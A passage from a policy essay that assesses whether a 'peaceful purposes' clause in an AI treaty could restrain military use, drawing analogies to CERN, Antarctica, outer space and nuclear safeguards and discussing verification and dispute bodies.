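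*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that some proposals for international AI research take CERN as a model. A joint AI laboratory with CERN's rule would have to refuse all five activities, including the translation, if a defence ministry asked for them. Its members could check compliance fairly easily from its budget, staff and contracts, but the rule would not restrict their own armies.

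Publication would matter more for the laboratory than it does for CERN, because an air force could download a published model and use it the same day, while turning a physics paper into a weapon takes much more work. If the laboratory kept its best models secret to prevent this, it would need rules on who could use them, and its members would again have to argue about which uses are peaceful.

### Why AI is not like Antarctica

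The older clauses cover places. The Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60° south latitude, and a government knows when its soldiers cross that line. No such line separates civilian from military AI, because an officer can use the same commercial service as a schoolteacher.

Compliance would also be harder to inspect than in Antarctica, where an inspector can recognize a fortification by sight. A hospital and an air force may run copies of the same model, and comparing their weights would show only that they were identical. The evidence of purpose is in users' requests and the model's answers, which are medical records at the hospital and military secrets at the air force.

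The place a treaty covers also stays the same, while the frontier of AI moves. A model that an air force adopted last year could fall outside the definition of "frontier" when a better one appeared, even if the air force still used it in the same way. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If "frontier" meant the best models in the world, China could argue that the clause did not apply to its army.

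The most important difference is military value at the time of signing. Governments gave up little by accepting limits in Antarctica, on the Moon and on the seabed, but the superpowers refused a peaceful purposes duty in Earth orbit, where they already had spy satellites. AI today is closer to Earth orbit in 1966 than to Antarctica in 1959, because the leading armies would have to give up tools they already use. Their existing practice would also affect how the treaty was interpreted. If armies were openly using frontier AI when governments signed, and nobody said they had to stop, a later claim that "peaceful" meant "non-military" would be weak.

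Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists similar objections to that comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the development. But Hatz argues that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they can show that a policy that worked for one technology would fail for another. Comparing AI with what the older clauses cover similarly suggests that a rule about large data centres could work, because these are few, fixed and visible from above, but that a rule about the purpose of every copy of a model probably could not.

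### Would a vague clause be better than none?

A vague clause has two advantages. Governments that would never accept a list of banned uses might sign it, as they signed the Outer Space Treaty. It would also give other countries grounds for complaint, which can help even when the complaint fails, as the AUKUS dispute shows. China has repeatedly put the submarines on the IAEA Board's agenda, and the three partners, who think its motives are political, say they have reported to every regular Board meeting since 2021. They would have had less reason to explain themselves without a treaty and a standing body to hear complaints.

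A loose promise can also become stricter. In nuclear trade, "peaceful purposes only" was tightened to include a ban on nuclear explosives, then inspections, then inspections of all the buyer's nuclear material. This took almost forty years from the first promises, and it took India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program.

Military practice can also support a permissive reading of a peaceful purposes clause, as it did with reconnaissance satellites. Armies' use of AI would support that reading from the day the treaty entered into force. Even if the clause failed to restrain armies, it could help them, because a general could describe choosing targets with AI as a peaceful use under international law. A company that refused to sell its models for targeting would then look stricter than the treaty, and its government could press it to give way. Opponents of a specific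 ban could also argue that the treaty already covered the subject.

Whether a peaceful purposes clause becomes stricter or looser over time seems to depend on who needs something from whom. Nuclear suppliers could tighten their terms because buyers wanted reactors and fuel. Countries that disliked spy satellites had nothing the superpowers needed to fly them. If an AI treaty followed this pattern, a vague clause would become stricter for countries that import chips and looser for the United States and China, which lead in AI and would answer mainly to each other. This would repeat the inequality that many states resent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

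A bare clause is therefore probably worth having only if the treaty also creates a body that meets regularly and sets a date for agreeing on definitions. On its own it would add little to the UN Charter and might make a better rule harder to negotiate.

### Choices that would change the results

Some definitions would change the results in the table. Writing "developed or used" would make the bare clause cover training. A threshold of computing power fixed in the treaty would keep older models covered as more powerful ones appeared, but it would miss small models that became dangerous through better methods.

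A list of banned acts would prohibit those acts however "peaceful" is interpreted. If the clause said that peaceful use excludes choosing targets for attack, even a government that reads "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" could not defend using AI to choose them. The list should include the words "among other things", as the Antarctic one does, so that the ban is not limited to the listed acts. The leading military powers would probably resist both the ban on choosing targets and the words "among other things".

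Notification takes less effort but is easy to neglect, as the missing Antarctic reports show. An AI treaty could avoid this by treating failure to report as a breach in itself. An undeclared training run in a military data centre would then be unlawful whatever its purpose, and inspectors could establish the breach without asking what the model was for.

Inspection would help most with rules about chips and training, and much less with rules about use. It would also risk exposing secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies would raise the same concern about their training methods, and armies would raise concerns about military secrets.

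The choice of who decides disputes could undo all the other choices. If each government judged its own uses, as the partners in the International Space Station do, every disputed entry in the table would become "lawful" for that government. A commission that needed consensus, like the one under the American–Russian nuclear treaties, would give the accused government a veto. The IAEA Board can find a state in breach without that state's consent, but as Wasil and colleagues note, it has to leave sanctions to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. A council of independent experts would be harder to block, but Finke expects governments to see it as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join.

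As a compromise, technical staff could establish the facts, such as how long the chips ran and whether the owner had declared the training, and the parties could then decide by majority vote whether the use was peaceful. The United States or China could still ignore a vote it lost, but it could no longer claim that the other parties agreed with its interpretation.
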